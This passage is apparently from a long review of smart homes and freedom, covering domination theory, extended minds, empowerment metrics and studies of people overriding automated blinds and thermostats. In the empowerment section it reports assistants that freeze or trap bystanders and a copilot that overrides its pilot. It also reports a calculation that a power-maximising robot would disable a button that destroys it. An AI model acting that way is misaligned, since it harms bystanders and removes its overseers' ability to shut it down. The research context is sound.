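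Casinos then added something very close to a smart environment. They record every bet, how fast each player presses the buttons and when she takes a break. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would use a player's history to predict her "pain point", the loss at which she would stop playing. Shortly before she reached it, an employee called a Luck Ambassador would bring her vouchers. Players disliked the interruptions, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine.

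Timms and Spurrett argue that gamblers who choose to go to a casino, even if, like many, they expect to lose some money while enjoying themselves, still have to decide repeatedly whether they have had enough. Each time, the casino gains if they carry on, and it has arranged their surroundings to keep them playing. Their choice to enter therefore does not settle whether the machine is helping them decide when to leave. Timms (2025), in *All ‘Dark patterns’ Are ‘Hostile patterns’*, extends the idea to screen design. For example, an app might put the button for joining a scheme on its front page and the one for leaving it four menus down.

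The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that this kind of manipulation can be common. Someone trying to mislead one passenger with a false underground map would have to replace maps across the network, and would gain very little. Timms and Spurrett accept this for maps, but argue that a casino controls the entire building, profits from anyone who walks in, and can track each visitor individually. The operator of a smart home has the same advantages, and the occupant cannot get away by going home, as a gambler can.

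A deeper objection is that people and their interests are both partly products of the scaffolding around them, as *Scaffolded Agents, for Better or Worse* (2025) points out. If a home has suggested takeaway meals every evening for five years, the tenant may now care a great deal about convenience and little about cooking. Judging the home by how well it serves those interests would mean using a standard that the home itself may have helped to set. The paper concludes that this makes evaluations based on interests uncertain, which is a modest and convincing claim.

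Timms and Spurrett partly answer this by allowing a narrower standard, success at the task itself. A gambler deciding whether to stop needs to know her real chances, whatever her tastes and however she came by them. This standard works less well for a home that does hundreds of small things with no clear measure of success. The interests test also largely misses constraints imposed out of kindness. A daughter who remotely locks her father's cooker because she fears a fire gains nothing at his expense, so the lock is not hostile under the test, even though it stops him from making himself an egg.

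### A lock that nobody has used

The father's complaint makes more sense under a theory about power rather than interests. Pettit is the leading modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, which goes back to the Roman contrast between a free citizen and a slave. A slave with an easygoing master might do as he liked all day, but only because the master let him. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time, so her latitude depends on the employer's permission.

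Pettit disagrees with Berlin, who compared freedom to having many open doors. Pettit adds to the comparison a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Someone who walks through an open door has met no obstacle, but the doorkeeper ultimately decides whether they can pass.

A lock can therefore constrain people even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose a landlord can lower a tenant's heating from his phone. He has never done it, but she thinks twice before complaining about the damp. Her hesitation shows why his power matters, but the theory does not depend on it. Pettit argues that people can be dominated without knowing it, and may learn only later how exposed they were. However, whoever holds the power must know they have it. If a thermostat's maker has forgotten that it contains a remote lock, nobody dominates anyone with that lock until someone finds it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies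 the same theory to AI and argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

Pettit limits the test in several ways. Without these limits it might seem to condemn almost everything, since any neighbour with bolt cutters could interfere with someone's electricity. "Arbitrary" means roughly unchecked, so a power counts for less if other people can hold its owner to rules. Power over the basic liberties matters most. These are the choices that are important for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs or moving house. People need only enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Interference that imposes only trivial penalties may need no safeguard, and social norms may be enough to restrain some of the powerful.

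Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the ideal contradicts itself. To be free from domination by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it, but a people that strong could also dominate any individual. Similarly, a regulator with the power to stop a utility from locking thermostats might also have the power to order a lock. Simpson's argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to abolish domination. It is less of a problem for using the test to compare arrangements, because a utility that must justify every lockout to a regulator has less discretion than one that answers to nobody.

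*Reconstructing republican freedom* (2013) raises an objection that seems more troublesome for this subject. It argues that modern domination works through routine and systems, whereas Pettit's account is about arbitrary interference. When a building's software lowers every flat to 17 °C at eleven at night, nobody is acting on a whim, and the landlord may have forgotten that the rule exists. A defender of Pettit could reply that somebody set the rule and can change it, and that this person is the doorkeeper. That reply works for a single landlord, but less well when a manufacturer's default, a managing agent's contract and a utility's tariff together make the bedroom cold, and none of the three parties could fix it alone.

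Niko Kolodny, in a 2023 book that Pettit answers, thinks the more serious evil is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. The people involved must register the difference in power in some way, such as by using it, welcoming it or submitting to it. Both must also be human, because Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank an individual below a collective body. On this view, a landlord who likes to mention that he can see the thermostat may well subordinate his tenant, but a utility cannot subordinate a customer. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too, but a theory that treats this as secondary fits poorly with homes and streets run mostly by companies and public bodies.

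### What living there does to a person

All these tests treat the person and the environment as separate. In 1998, Andy Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the line between them is less clear than it looks. Their example is Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as somebody else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, provided that he consults it regularly, has it easily available and accepts its contents more or less automatically. Philosophers now call these conditions "trust and glue".

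If a smart home were part of its occupant's mind in this way, its help might seem no more constraining than her own memory. White and colleagues, who include Clark, find that the conditions fit such homes badly. They imagine a man called Utto who works from home and suffers from stress. Sensors track his sleep, blood sugar and work, and the home uses the data to rearrange his day. It holds back emails while he concentrates, pays bills he would otherwise neglect, makes shopping apps harder to open, and changes the rhythm of the lights to calm him.

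Otto has to open his notebook, whereas Utto's home changes which actions look inviting before he does anything. Otto trusts his notebook because it is predictable, but Utto's home may surprise him by design to break up a harmful routine, such as avoiding other people. The paper compares this to Otto letting a well-meaning friend slip the occasional surprise into the notebook. Otto also carries his notebook everywhere, while Utto has to leave his home behind when he travels.

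"Glue" is further complicated because a device can become part of someone's thinking either by filling a gap, as the notebook does for Otto, or by replacing an ability the person already had. White and colleagues give the example of losing the ability to find one's way around a city after starting to use GPS. The loss of skill that makes a person dependent on a device can therefore also help the device qualify as part of her mind, so a device that is part of someone's mind can still constrain her.

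The paper still concludes that smart environments can extend the mind, but it needs a different theory, active inference, to support this conclusion. Active inference holds that brains constantly predict what will happen and act to reduce uncertainty. On this view, the mind's boundaries shift from task to task as the brain draws on whatever helps. Utto's home extends his allostasis, the adjustments his body makes to meet demands on it. Rain on the window may help him concentrate, but it is not part of his mind, because nobody selects or maintains it for that purpose. Lights that respond to his state in real time are a better candidate for being part of his mind.

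This may be right about minds, but it doesn't settle what is good for Utto. White and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly predictable home could satisfy his genuine preferences and still harm him by pandering to the lower ones. A man who is afraid to look at his bank balance might be calmer in a home that never reminded him of it. Carter (2025) notes in *Relational equality for extended minds* that philosophers have written little about the moral implications of extended minds. One implication would be that outside control is more serious, because a company that changed Utto's settings would be interfering with his mind as well as his lamps.

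It is also unclear whether such help lasts. *Are ambient smart environments sufficient for developing good habits?* argues that acquiring good habits takes motivation, effort and long practice, which advocates overlook when they hope an environment can nudge people out of bad habits without their having to think about it. If Utto's home gets him out for a walk each evening by dimming the lights and slowing down his phone, he may not learn why he wants to walk, and he may stop when he moves house. The paper recommends combining adaptive technology with stable surroundings that openly invite people to do something. A pair of walking shoes by the door is a simple example. *Smart worlds and broken habits* adds that habits depend on moving between separate, stable settings in which people can tell what is going on, which is harder when a kitchen is also a shop and a clinic.

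These are philosophical arguments rather than trial results, and nobody has shown that living in a smart home worsens people's habits. But they suggest that help becomes constraint when it leaves a person less able to form and pursue her own aims, even if she is content and nobody else profits.

This test may be paternalistic, because somebody has to decide which abilities a person ought to keep, and plenty of people are happy never to read a map again. It also suits some people much better than others. *Home as mind* (2025) considers dementia care in which AI is built so thoroughly into a person's surroundings that it becomes part of the atmosphere. If a woman can no longer learn a routine, letting her home take it over deprives her of no useful practice and may let her live there longer, so it would be cruel to make her work harder for the sake of her character.

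One way to reduce the worry is to help people without choosing a direction for them. *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility* describes "two-way scaffolds", which make healthy and unhealthy options equally easy to pursue. A kitchen assistant that finds a recipe for chips as readily as one for salad saves its user time and lets her decide what sort of eater to become.

### Agreeing in advance

People ask for many of these constraints. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and Utto may want his home to block shopping apps at midnight because he knows he will be tempted to use them then. Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson, whom White and colleagues cite, argue that the will itself extends into the environment, since people rearrange their surroundings to make difficult things easier. A constraint that a person has agreed to may seem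 to pass all four tests.

For Pettit, a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it, but a restriction that remains subject to her own will does not count as a hindrance. In an example from his earlier work, a man gives his neighbour the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only at a day's notice. He cannot have a drink tonight, but he can have one tomorrow if he still wants it, so he remains in charge as long as she does as he asked. If she stops caring what he thinks and keeps the key, she is hindering him.

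Consent therefore deals with the complaint about blocked options quite well, as long as the person knew which options she was giving up. In a smart environment, she often may not have known. Brey observes that people often authorise the use of their data with very little understanding of what a company will collect or do with it. He also points out that computing can't be unobtrusive if people have to be asked every time. Designers have to build the permissions in beforehand, so users lose control over how they give them.

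Agreement is a weaker answer to the other complaints. The gambler agreed to play, but she did not agree to let the machine misrepresent her chances each time she wonders whether to stop. Agreeing to someone's power does not put a check on it either. A worker who signs a contract allowing her employer to fire her at will still depends on the employer's goodwill, and it helps her more to be able to leave or to make the employer give reasons. And if an environment changes what people want, their later satisfaction with it is poor evidence that they were right to agree. Utto could partly protect himself by deciding in advance to switch the system off for a month each year and see how he gets on.

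### A thermostat that the utility can lock

In a scheme like Xcel's in Colorado, the utility may lock a household's thermostat at 79 °F (26 °C) in an emergency, but the household can undo any other adjustment. A household might go through one summer with no emergency, and the next summer the utility might lock its thermostat for a single afternoon.

| Test | The summer without a lockout | The afternoon of the lockout |
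|---|---|---|
| Blocked options or displaced judgement | No constraint | Constraint, because the cooler settings are unavailable |
| Interests | No constraint | Depends on whether one counts the afternoon or the whole year |
| Unchecked power | Constraint, if the utility alone decides when to lock | The same constraint, plus actual interference |
| Formation of the person | Hardly any | Hardly any |

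The two views disagree most about a summer in which the utility never locks a thermostat. A regulator who cares only about blocked options can wait for a lockout and then count the people it affected, but one who cares about unchecked power has to read the contract beforehand. Xcel's 2019 terms in Minnesota let the company change the scheme's rules at any time, which comes close to the power of Pettit's doorkeeper. A contract could instead allow a lock only when an independent grid operator declares an emergency, limit it to four hours and entitle customers to compensation if the utility breaks these rules. Those terms would make the utility's power much less arbitrary without any change to the thermostat.

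How much this power matters also depends on who lives in the house. A few hours at 79 °F may be a trivial penalty that a healthy adult needs no special protection from, but the safety of someone with a heart condition and a weak air conditioner would depend on the utility's decision.

The interests test is the least settled. If the task is to keep the house cool that afternoon, the lock defeats it and the utility benefits. Over a year, the household also receives its $25 credit and may avoid a blackout. The lock may not be scaffolding, since Timms and Spurrett's definition is about structures that change how people think through a task, and a lock mostly just stops the dial from working. Their idea applies better to the enrolment page, where customers rely on the utility's own description of the scheme to decide whether to join. If that page falsely promises that they can opt out of any event,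 it misleads them in much the same way as the reels mislead the gambler, and the utility gains a member.

The lockout hardly matters to formation, because one hot afternoon will not change anybody's character. The ordinary adjustments matter slightly more, because they happen without the household having to learn anything about peak demand. A text message at noon asking people to close the curtains and cool the house early would teach them something they could use in any home, though the grid operator could rely on it less. The same test raises more doubts about the helpful thermostat that learns its tenant's routine and never refuses a command, even though the other tests raise few.

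Consent changes these verdicts only for some people. Customers whom Colorado's 2022 lockout took by surprise had not knowingly agreed to it. A customer who knew about the lock, and could leave the scheme before the next summer without paying, would be in roughly the same position as the man who gave away the key to his drinks cabinet. She could not override the lock that afternoon, which is the point of the arrangement, but she could leave the scheme afterwards. If her elderly father lives with her, however, the lock also applies to him, although he never signed up for it.

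## Can the loss of freedom be measured?

A regulator may want to know how much a locked thermostat constrains people, if only to compare it with one that occasionally ignores a command. Economists have tried to measure freedom by the options a person has. Computer scientists, who wanted a number that a machine could calculate, have looked at how much a person's actions affect what happens next.

### Counting the options

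The simplest way to measure freedom is to count the available options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions must use this method. The first is that two menus with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which one offers more freedom.

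Suppose a thermostat stuck at 17 °C offers as much freedom as one stuck at 22 °C, and that they remain equal if both gain a setting of 19 °C. Repeating this step shows that any two thermostats with two settings are equal. If two settings offer more freedom than one, adding another to each side shows that three offer more than two, and so on. Only the number of settings then matters. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive", and a tenant whose thermostat was stuck at 35 °C would probably disagree that it offered as much freedom as one stuck at 22 °C.

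Sen's *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* objects that the value of the options matters as well as their number. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that, if freedom is measured by counting options, a menu with only a rotten apple offers as much freedom as a menu with only a good one. Likewise, a thermostat dial with ten settings between 5 and 14 °C would offer as much freedom as one with ten settings between 16 and 25 °C. Counting also makes trivial differences look like more freedom, since a dial marked in tenths of a degree has ten times as many settings as one marked in whole degrees.

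Most people nevertheless seem to judge freedom by counting options. Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals. The overwhelming majority ranked the menus' freedom as if by the number of hospitals on them, but most took quality into account when judging which menu was better overall. More than 80% preferred a freer menu at least once even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. Sen's objection may therefore have more to do with the value of freedom than with the amount.

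One way to account for both the number and the value of options is to consider what a person might want later. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) describes a ranking in which one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person may turn out to have. A tenant might want 18 °C on an ordinary night, 20 °C when she is ill and 23 °C when her sister brings a baby. A dial with those three settings then offers her more freedom than one with ten settings below 15 °C. However, this method leaves many pairs of menus unranked. If one thermostat offers only 18 and 20 °C and another only 20 and 23 °C, each is better on some nights.

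### Bits of control

All these methods assume that an option works when somebody chooses it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure that also applies to unreliable controls. They wanted a general-purpose goal for artificial creatures, and took one of their examples from the board game Othello, where players with more available moves tend to do better. They defined empowerment as

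E = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions.

Mutual information can be pictured as a guessing game. Someone in the flat can see the thermometer but not the dial, and has to guess which setting the tenant chose. The mutual information is how much the thermometer reading reduces the guesser's uncertainty about the setting, on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

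The measure uses the maximum because it should describe the controls rather than the tenant's habits. If she always chooses 20 °C, the guesser learns nothing new from the thermometer, even though she could have chosen another temperature. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The maximum is one bit, which corresponds to a choice between two different effects.

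Take a thermostat with ten settings that each reliably produce a different temperature. The reading always identifies the setting, so the tenant's empowerment is log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. During a lockout, every command leads to the same temperature and her empowerment is 0. If the thermostat ignores 15% of commands at random and leaves the room at an eleventh temperature, the guesser learns the setting 85% of the time and nothing otherwise. Her empowerment is then 0.85 × 3.32 = 2.82 bits, about the same as with a perfectly reliable thermostat with seven settings.

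These results depend on what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right is the same action if one looks only at the page, but not if one also feels the hand move. Suppose the utility locks a thermostat but the screen still shows whatever temperature the tenant asks for. If the screen counts as part of what she senses, her empowerment is still 3.32 bits, though the room stays at 26 °C.

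The score depends just as much on the time horizon. A flat that takes an hour to warm up is at nearly the same temperature five minutes after any command, so a good heating system scores close to zero over five minutes. Klyubin and colleagues leave the number of time steps open, so whoever applies the measure has to choose it.

### Machines that try to raise the score

An assistant that increases a person's empowerment might help her without knowing what she wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this to clearing a hallway so that she can walk down it, instead of carrying her to wherever the assistant thinks she is going.

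The first test of the idea used a simulated person trapped by blocks in the middle of a grid. When any square could be her goal, an assistant that tried to infer the goal from her movements succeeded in only 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. An assistant that raised her empowerment succeeded every time. When there were only two possible goals and the assistant knew both, inference also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps against 4.8 for the empowerment method.

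Twenty people then played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft with help from a software copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also tried to raise a rough approximation of empowerment. This is a large improvement for a method with no information about the landing site. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft stable and easy to control but prevented the pilot from landing it.

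*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second person. In its grids, an assistant helps a user while a bystander acts independently. Both people are simulated, and each earns a reward for reaching a goal. They don't compete, because they can stand on the goal square together. The researchers trained assistants on four measures of the user's influence or choice, none of which required information about anyone's goals.

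In the first grid, the assistant pushed a box to free the user and left it in a hallway, where it trapped the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The bystander was also worse off when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it had no body and could move any box from a distance. In a fourth grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. Nobody rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to freeze her more and more often because this increased the user's empowerment.

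Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid with the key and the goal in different places, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. All 110 versions had the same walls, including the narrow hallway, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck of this sort, so the result doesn't show that such assistants would harm bystanders in 96% of homes. But real homes have plenty of bottlenecks, such as the only bathroom or the only thermostat.

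The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only her.

### Two people and one thermostat

Suppose two people share the ten-setting thermostat, but it responds only to the first. She has 3.32 bits of empowerment, while the second person has 0 because nothing he does to the dial changes the temperature. Measuring only her control would make the system look perfect.

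A fairer thermostat might pick one of the two occupants at random every hour and obey that person. If neither can predict what the other will choose or tell whose command took effect, each has only about 0.9 bits of empowerment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found more generally that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment. The occupants' combined 1.8 bits is less than the first had alone, so an assistant that maximised the sum of their scores would give one person full control of the thermostat.

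Adding up people's scores worked better in the grids because the bystander could usually regain the use of her hallway without the user losing the way out. A thermostat can't be set to both 18 and 22 °C, so giving one person more control leaves the other with less. Who gets their way then depends on how their scores are combined, and simple addition is a poor choice.

### Measuring what people can achieve

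In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by the goals she can attain rather than the effects she can have. For each of a wide range of goals she might have, they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They apply an exponent to each probability, which they suggest should be 2, then add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Somebody who can choose between ten goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliability, so one goal she is certain to attain counts as much as four that she has a 50% chance of attaining.

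This measure can also account for human error. Suppose a tenant has a fiddly dial and hits the temperature she wants 60% of the time if it has six settings, but only 45% of the time if it has ten. Leaving delay aside, her power is log₂(6 × 0.6²) = 1.11 bits with six settings and 1.02 bits with ten, so the extra settings reduce her power. A button hidden four menus down would also lower the score, because it takes longer to reach and she might give up. The result is only as good as the model of her behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out how often people give up.

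Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects whoever has least. At one setting of their formula, if two people each have one bit of power and one loses it, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. The thermostat that responds to only one occupant would score poorly by this standard.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far empowerment can diverge from getting what one wants. In its example, a person has four possible goals and seven switches that serve none of them. If an assistant lets her flip the switches but blocks all four goals, her empowerment over three steps is 9 bits. If it freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she likes, her empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore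 leave her the switches and block her goals. In a smart home, this would be like letting a resident control seven coloured lights but locking her out of the boiler controls.

Shuffled labels cause a similar problem. If each setting produces a different wrong temperature, such as 17 °C when the dial is set to 22 °C, the setting can still be worked out exactly from the thermometer reading. The dial's empowerment is therefore 3.32 bits, but a tenant who trusts the labels never gets the temperature she wants.

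Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a measure that an operator could calculate from its records. It compares how often people achieve their goal with how often they would achieve it by chance, and gives a minimum for how much information about their goals the outcome contains. For the thermostat that ignores 15% of commands, the two rates are 85% and 8.5% if people want each of the ten temperatures equally often. The minimum is then 2.43 bits, below the true value of 2.82. For a locked thermostat, the two rates are equal and the minimum is zero.

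The method requires someone to record what each person wanted, which is hard to do accurately because a tenant who has given up on the dial leaves no failed commands in the log. An operator would also have to check that people get what they want more often than chance, because a dial that reliably gives the wrong temperature can also score above zero.

So far, the evidence for these newer measures comes from proofs, toy models and simulations, including a gridworld experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). It may also be safer to use them to measure people's power than to build machines that maximise it. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot built to maximise human power would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it. The robot would remove this override because it calculates that losing its help for good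 would leave people with less power.

### Power that leaves no trace in the score

If a landlord can lock a tenant's thermostat but never does, the tenant's score stays at 3.32 bits all year. Pettit would say that the landlord still dominates her. One could lower the score to account for the probability of a lock, but a one-in-a-thousand chance would barely change it, and a random fault with the same probability would change it just as little. Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, which is the main issue between a landlord and a tenant.

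A count of options also leaves out how a person came to have them. Foster imagines a graduate named Jill who becomes a teacher. Society might have removed engineering from her options because she is a woman, a village chief might have pressed her to prefer teaching, or an official might have made the choice for her. Only the first of these would change the count. In a smart home, a well-timed suggestion is like the chief's pressure because it can influence what a resident prefers without removing any settings.

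Averages can hide even an actual lockout. If a utility locks a thermostat for four of the 2,928 hours from June through September, the household's average empowerment for the period falls from 3.322 to 3.317 bits. The loss looks negligible, but an elderly resident may most need to cool the house during those four hours. A regulator would learn more from the number of hours at zero bits, counted separately for each person in the home and reported with the outdoor temperature.

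## Do people use an override when they have one?

Office workers often overrule automatic blinds, and many switch the automation off permanently. Households whose utility adjusts their heating or air conditioning usually leave the adjustment alone. Both groups can take back control with a switch, a dial or a button on a phone, so how much people use an override depends on more than whether they have one.

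### Blinds in forty Dutch offices

Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, recorded the use of motorised exterior venetian blinds in 40 Dutch offices for five months. The blinds moved automatically, but occupants could adjust them or switch the automatic mode off. The researchers counted 3,433 adjustments, an average of 0.86 per office per day, and occupants made 73.6% of them. In most of the offices, the occupants switched the automatic mode off. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (2014), a second paper on the same offices, adds that most people did so permanently.

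The 73.6% includes every adjustment made after the automatic mode was switched off, when only people could move the blinds, so it does not mean that people reversed three-quarters of what the system did. They made only about 0.6 adjustments per office per day. The permanent switch-off is better evidence that they did not want the system, because it took one action and they never undid it.

*Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019) summarises the reasons the Dutch occupants gave. Most said the system did not work as they wished. About 70% used the blinds to reduce glare and only 5% mentioned heat, so a system that lowered the blinds to keep a room cool would meet a need that few of them had mentioned. Occupants lowered the blinds more on sunny days, but the correlation was modest (0.35), so the weather was also a poor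 guide to what they wanted.

Whether people override automatic blinds also depends on which way the blinds move. In an earlier study by Reinhart and Voss, which Lolli and colleagues also describe, office workers accepted the blinds going up but raised them again 88% of the time when they came down to keep out the sun.

### Comfort with and without control

Researchers have tested whether people are more comfortable when they have control by comparing rooms that differ in little else. Lolli and colleagues had 11 people work in two identical test rooms in Trondheim, Norway, over 19 days. In one room, a computer ran the ceiling lights and the blind, and nobody could override it. In the other, people used wall switches. They rated the light "just right" 67% of the time in the automatic room and 81% of the time in the manual one. The ceiling lights used 8.6 kWh of electricity in the automatic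 room and 3.4 kWh in the manual one.

Automation did badly here partly because of its settings. The computer lowered the blind only when the light on the desk passed 3,000 lux, about six times the usual level for office work. The researchers had tried a limit of 2,000 lux, but the blind then made the room so dim that the ceiling lights came on. They suggest reconsidering the 3,000 lux limit in future work. The result shows that a badly tuned system can be unpleasant when nobody can correct it, but it is weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake.

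*"Our Inherent Desire for Control"* (Brambilla, Alavi and colleagues, 2017) reports a Swiss experiment in which 19 people spent an hour in each of two identical offices. They could open the window and move the shading in one office, while the other was fully automatic, with no override. The automatic shading and ventilation never activated during a session, and the sensors measured no important difference in light or temperature. People still rated the manual room higher afterwards, at 0.64 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported greater satisfaction or comfort in the manual room, and only three of those seven had touched the window.

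The paper concludes that the mere possibility of control can work like a placebo. This is plausible and fits the hospital menus in the previous section, where most people at least once preferred a longer list even though it had no better hospital on it. But the difference between the rooms was not statistically significant, and testing 19 people in a room for an hour cannot show how they would feel after a year.

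Neither experiment included automation with an override, which most designers recommend. *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) tested this arrangement with 11 volunteers in an open-plan office in Vittorio Veneto, Italy, over three 17-day periods in autumn 2020. In the first and third periods, software tilted the blinds' slats to block glare, and an override paused it for 30 minutes. In the second, the volunteers controlled the blinds manually.

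The volunteers were more satisfied with the automated periods, and the improvement in satisfaction with temperature was greatest among those who sat near the windows. When they controlled the blinds by hand, they closed them only once the sun bothered them. Under manual control, the desks nearest the glass spent 73 hours above 27 °C, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the automated periods. But the volunteers pressed the discomfort button more often about lack of daylight and view when the software was running, and they were evenly split on whether the software was disruptive.

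Oddly, the participants also felt they had more personal control when the software was making most of the decisions. They may have been comfortable enough not to notice what they couldn't change, and their ratings of control did rise and fall with their ratings of temperature and daylight. Or they may actually have had more control, since they could still move the blinds whenever they liked and had fewer problems to deal with. Eleven people on a pandemic rota are too few to choose between these explanations. Because the software always resumed control after half an hour, we also cannot tell from the study whether they would have switched it off for good, as the Dutch did.

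Larger reviews have not found a clear winner. De la Barra, Brembilla and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of automated façades on comfort and energy*, examined 91 studies of automatic blinds, windows and tinted glass in offices. Six compared people's satisfaction with daylight under automatic and manual control, and three of those favoured automation. The results of one of the six, a pilot by Vine and colleagues, suggest why the evidence is so mixed:

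| Share of people satisfied with | Fully automatic | Automatic with override | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighting | 57% | 71% | 64% |
| The control system | 7% | 29% | 57% |

People liked the light best when software set it and they could correct it, but they liked the control system best when they ran it themselves. How successful automation looks therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask about the light or the control system.

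### When the utility acts first

The best evidence from homes is a Canadian experiment reported in *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It followed about 1,000 households for 17 months. Around 600 took part in "peak events", three-hour periods on weekday mornings or evenings when the electricity company paid them to use less. The usual reward was C$1 for cutting consumption by 10%, C$2 for 30% and C$3 for 50%. Each household had its own random schedule of three or four events a month, so the researchers could compare its consumption during events with its consumption at other times and with other households' consumption in the same hour.

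The households were in three groups. The manual group, with 242 households, received a notice of each event and had to turn things down by hand. A second group of 184 also received equipment that let them control their electric heating, water heaters or car chargers from a phone. The third group, with 177 households, had the same equipment, but the company turned the devices down for them at each event. Households in this group could stop this by pressing a button in the app.

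During events, the manual group cut its electricity use by 5.3% and the group with remote controls by 4.8%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The group whose devices the company turned down cut its use by 26.3%.

The two groups with equipment had the same devices, notices and rewards but different defaults, and either could have produced the other's result with a few taps on a phone. Changing the default made a difference of more than 20 percentage points, whereas adding remote control without changing the default made no difference. Even the effort of tapping a phone stopped most people from taking part.

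The same reluctance seems to have applied to overriding. Households in the third group opted out only 4% of the time, counting each device at each event separately. With three or four events a month, that is about one override per device every seven months. They were not much harder to recruit either, as 42% of invited households joined the automatic scheme and 48% joined the one with remote controls.

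When the company doubled the top reward to C$6 for some evening events, none of the groups cut their use significantly more. Attention had a clearer effect. In the two groups that had to act for themselves, households cut their use by about 2% on days when they did not open the app and about 6% on days when they did. The few that saved as much as a typical automatic household opened the app on more than half of all days.

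### How often households opt out

Most of the Canadian events took place outside the summer, and opting out is less urgent when a living room is slightly cooler than when a bedroom is hot. Air conditioning schemes have higher opt-out rates. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) used data from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America and found an opt-out rate of 14.8% in California over the 2019 season.

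A small electricity cooperative in southern Indiana saw a similar rate. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (Dayem and Mercier, 2021) evaluated its pilot, which gave members free thermostats. On average, 13% opted out of each of ten summer events and 6% out of each of eight winter events. The rates ranged from 6% to 23% in summer and from 2% to 13% in winter, and both peaks came on the second of two consecutive event days. One household opted out before the event began on the first of the two summer days, and 21 did on the next, apparently because they had just been through an event and did not want another.

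*Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports an even higher rate, with users overriding 35% of the events in its data, which came from the same thermostat maker as the Indiana devices. These percentages are hard to compare because the schemes adjust temperatures by different amounts and researchers define an override differently. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 US households, found that people who had overridden before were more likely to do it again. An average of 15% may therefore combine a majority who hardly ever opt out with a minority who do so constantly.

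Utilities can lower the average override rate by removing customers who often opt out. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that Californian utilities routinely do this, which makes the remaining customers look more tolerant. Their own trial, run by the energy company Olivine, kept such customers in. It covered 75 thermostats in 63 Californian households over seven test seasons between 2023 and 2025, and participants could always override.

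In the spring of 2025, Olivine sent a new temperature setting every hour to follow the price of electricity more closely. Participants received up to seven notifications in a single control period, and no thermostat completed all the changes on any test day. In the other seasons, when Olivine did not send a new signal every hour, many thermostats completed their events. Bourg and colleagues attribute the spring results to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction.

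People probably do dislike constant changes, but the result is less dramatic than it sounds. The trial counted a signal as "rejected" when a thermostat was not in cooling mode, so some households may just have had their air conditioning off. The test took place in May, rejections were especially common that spring, and in the trial as a whole they were more frequent in cooler weather. A thermostat also had to complete every hourly change to count as a success, so it had several chances a day to fail.

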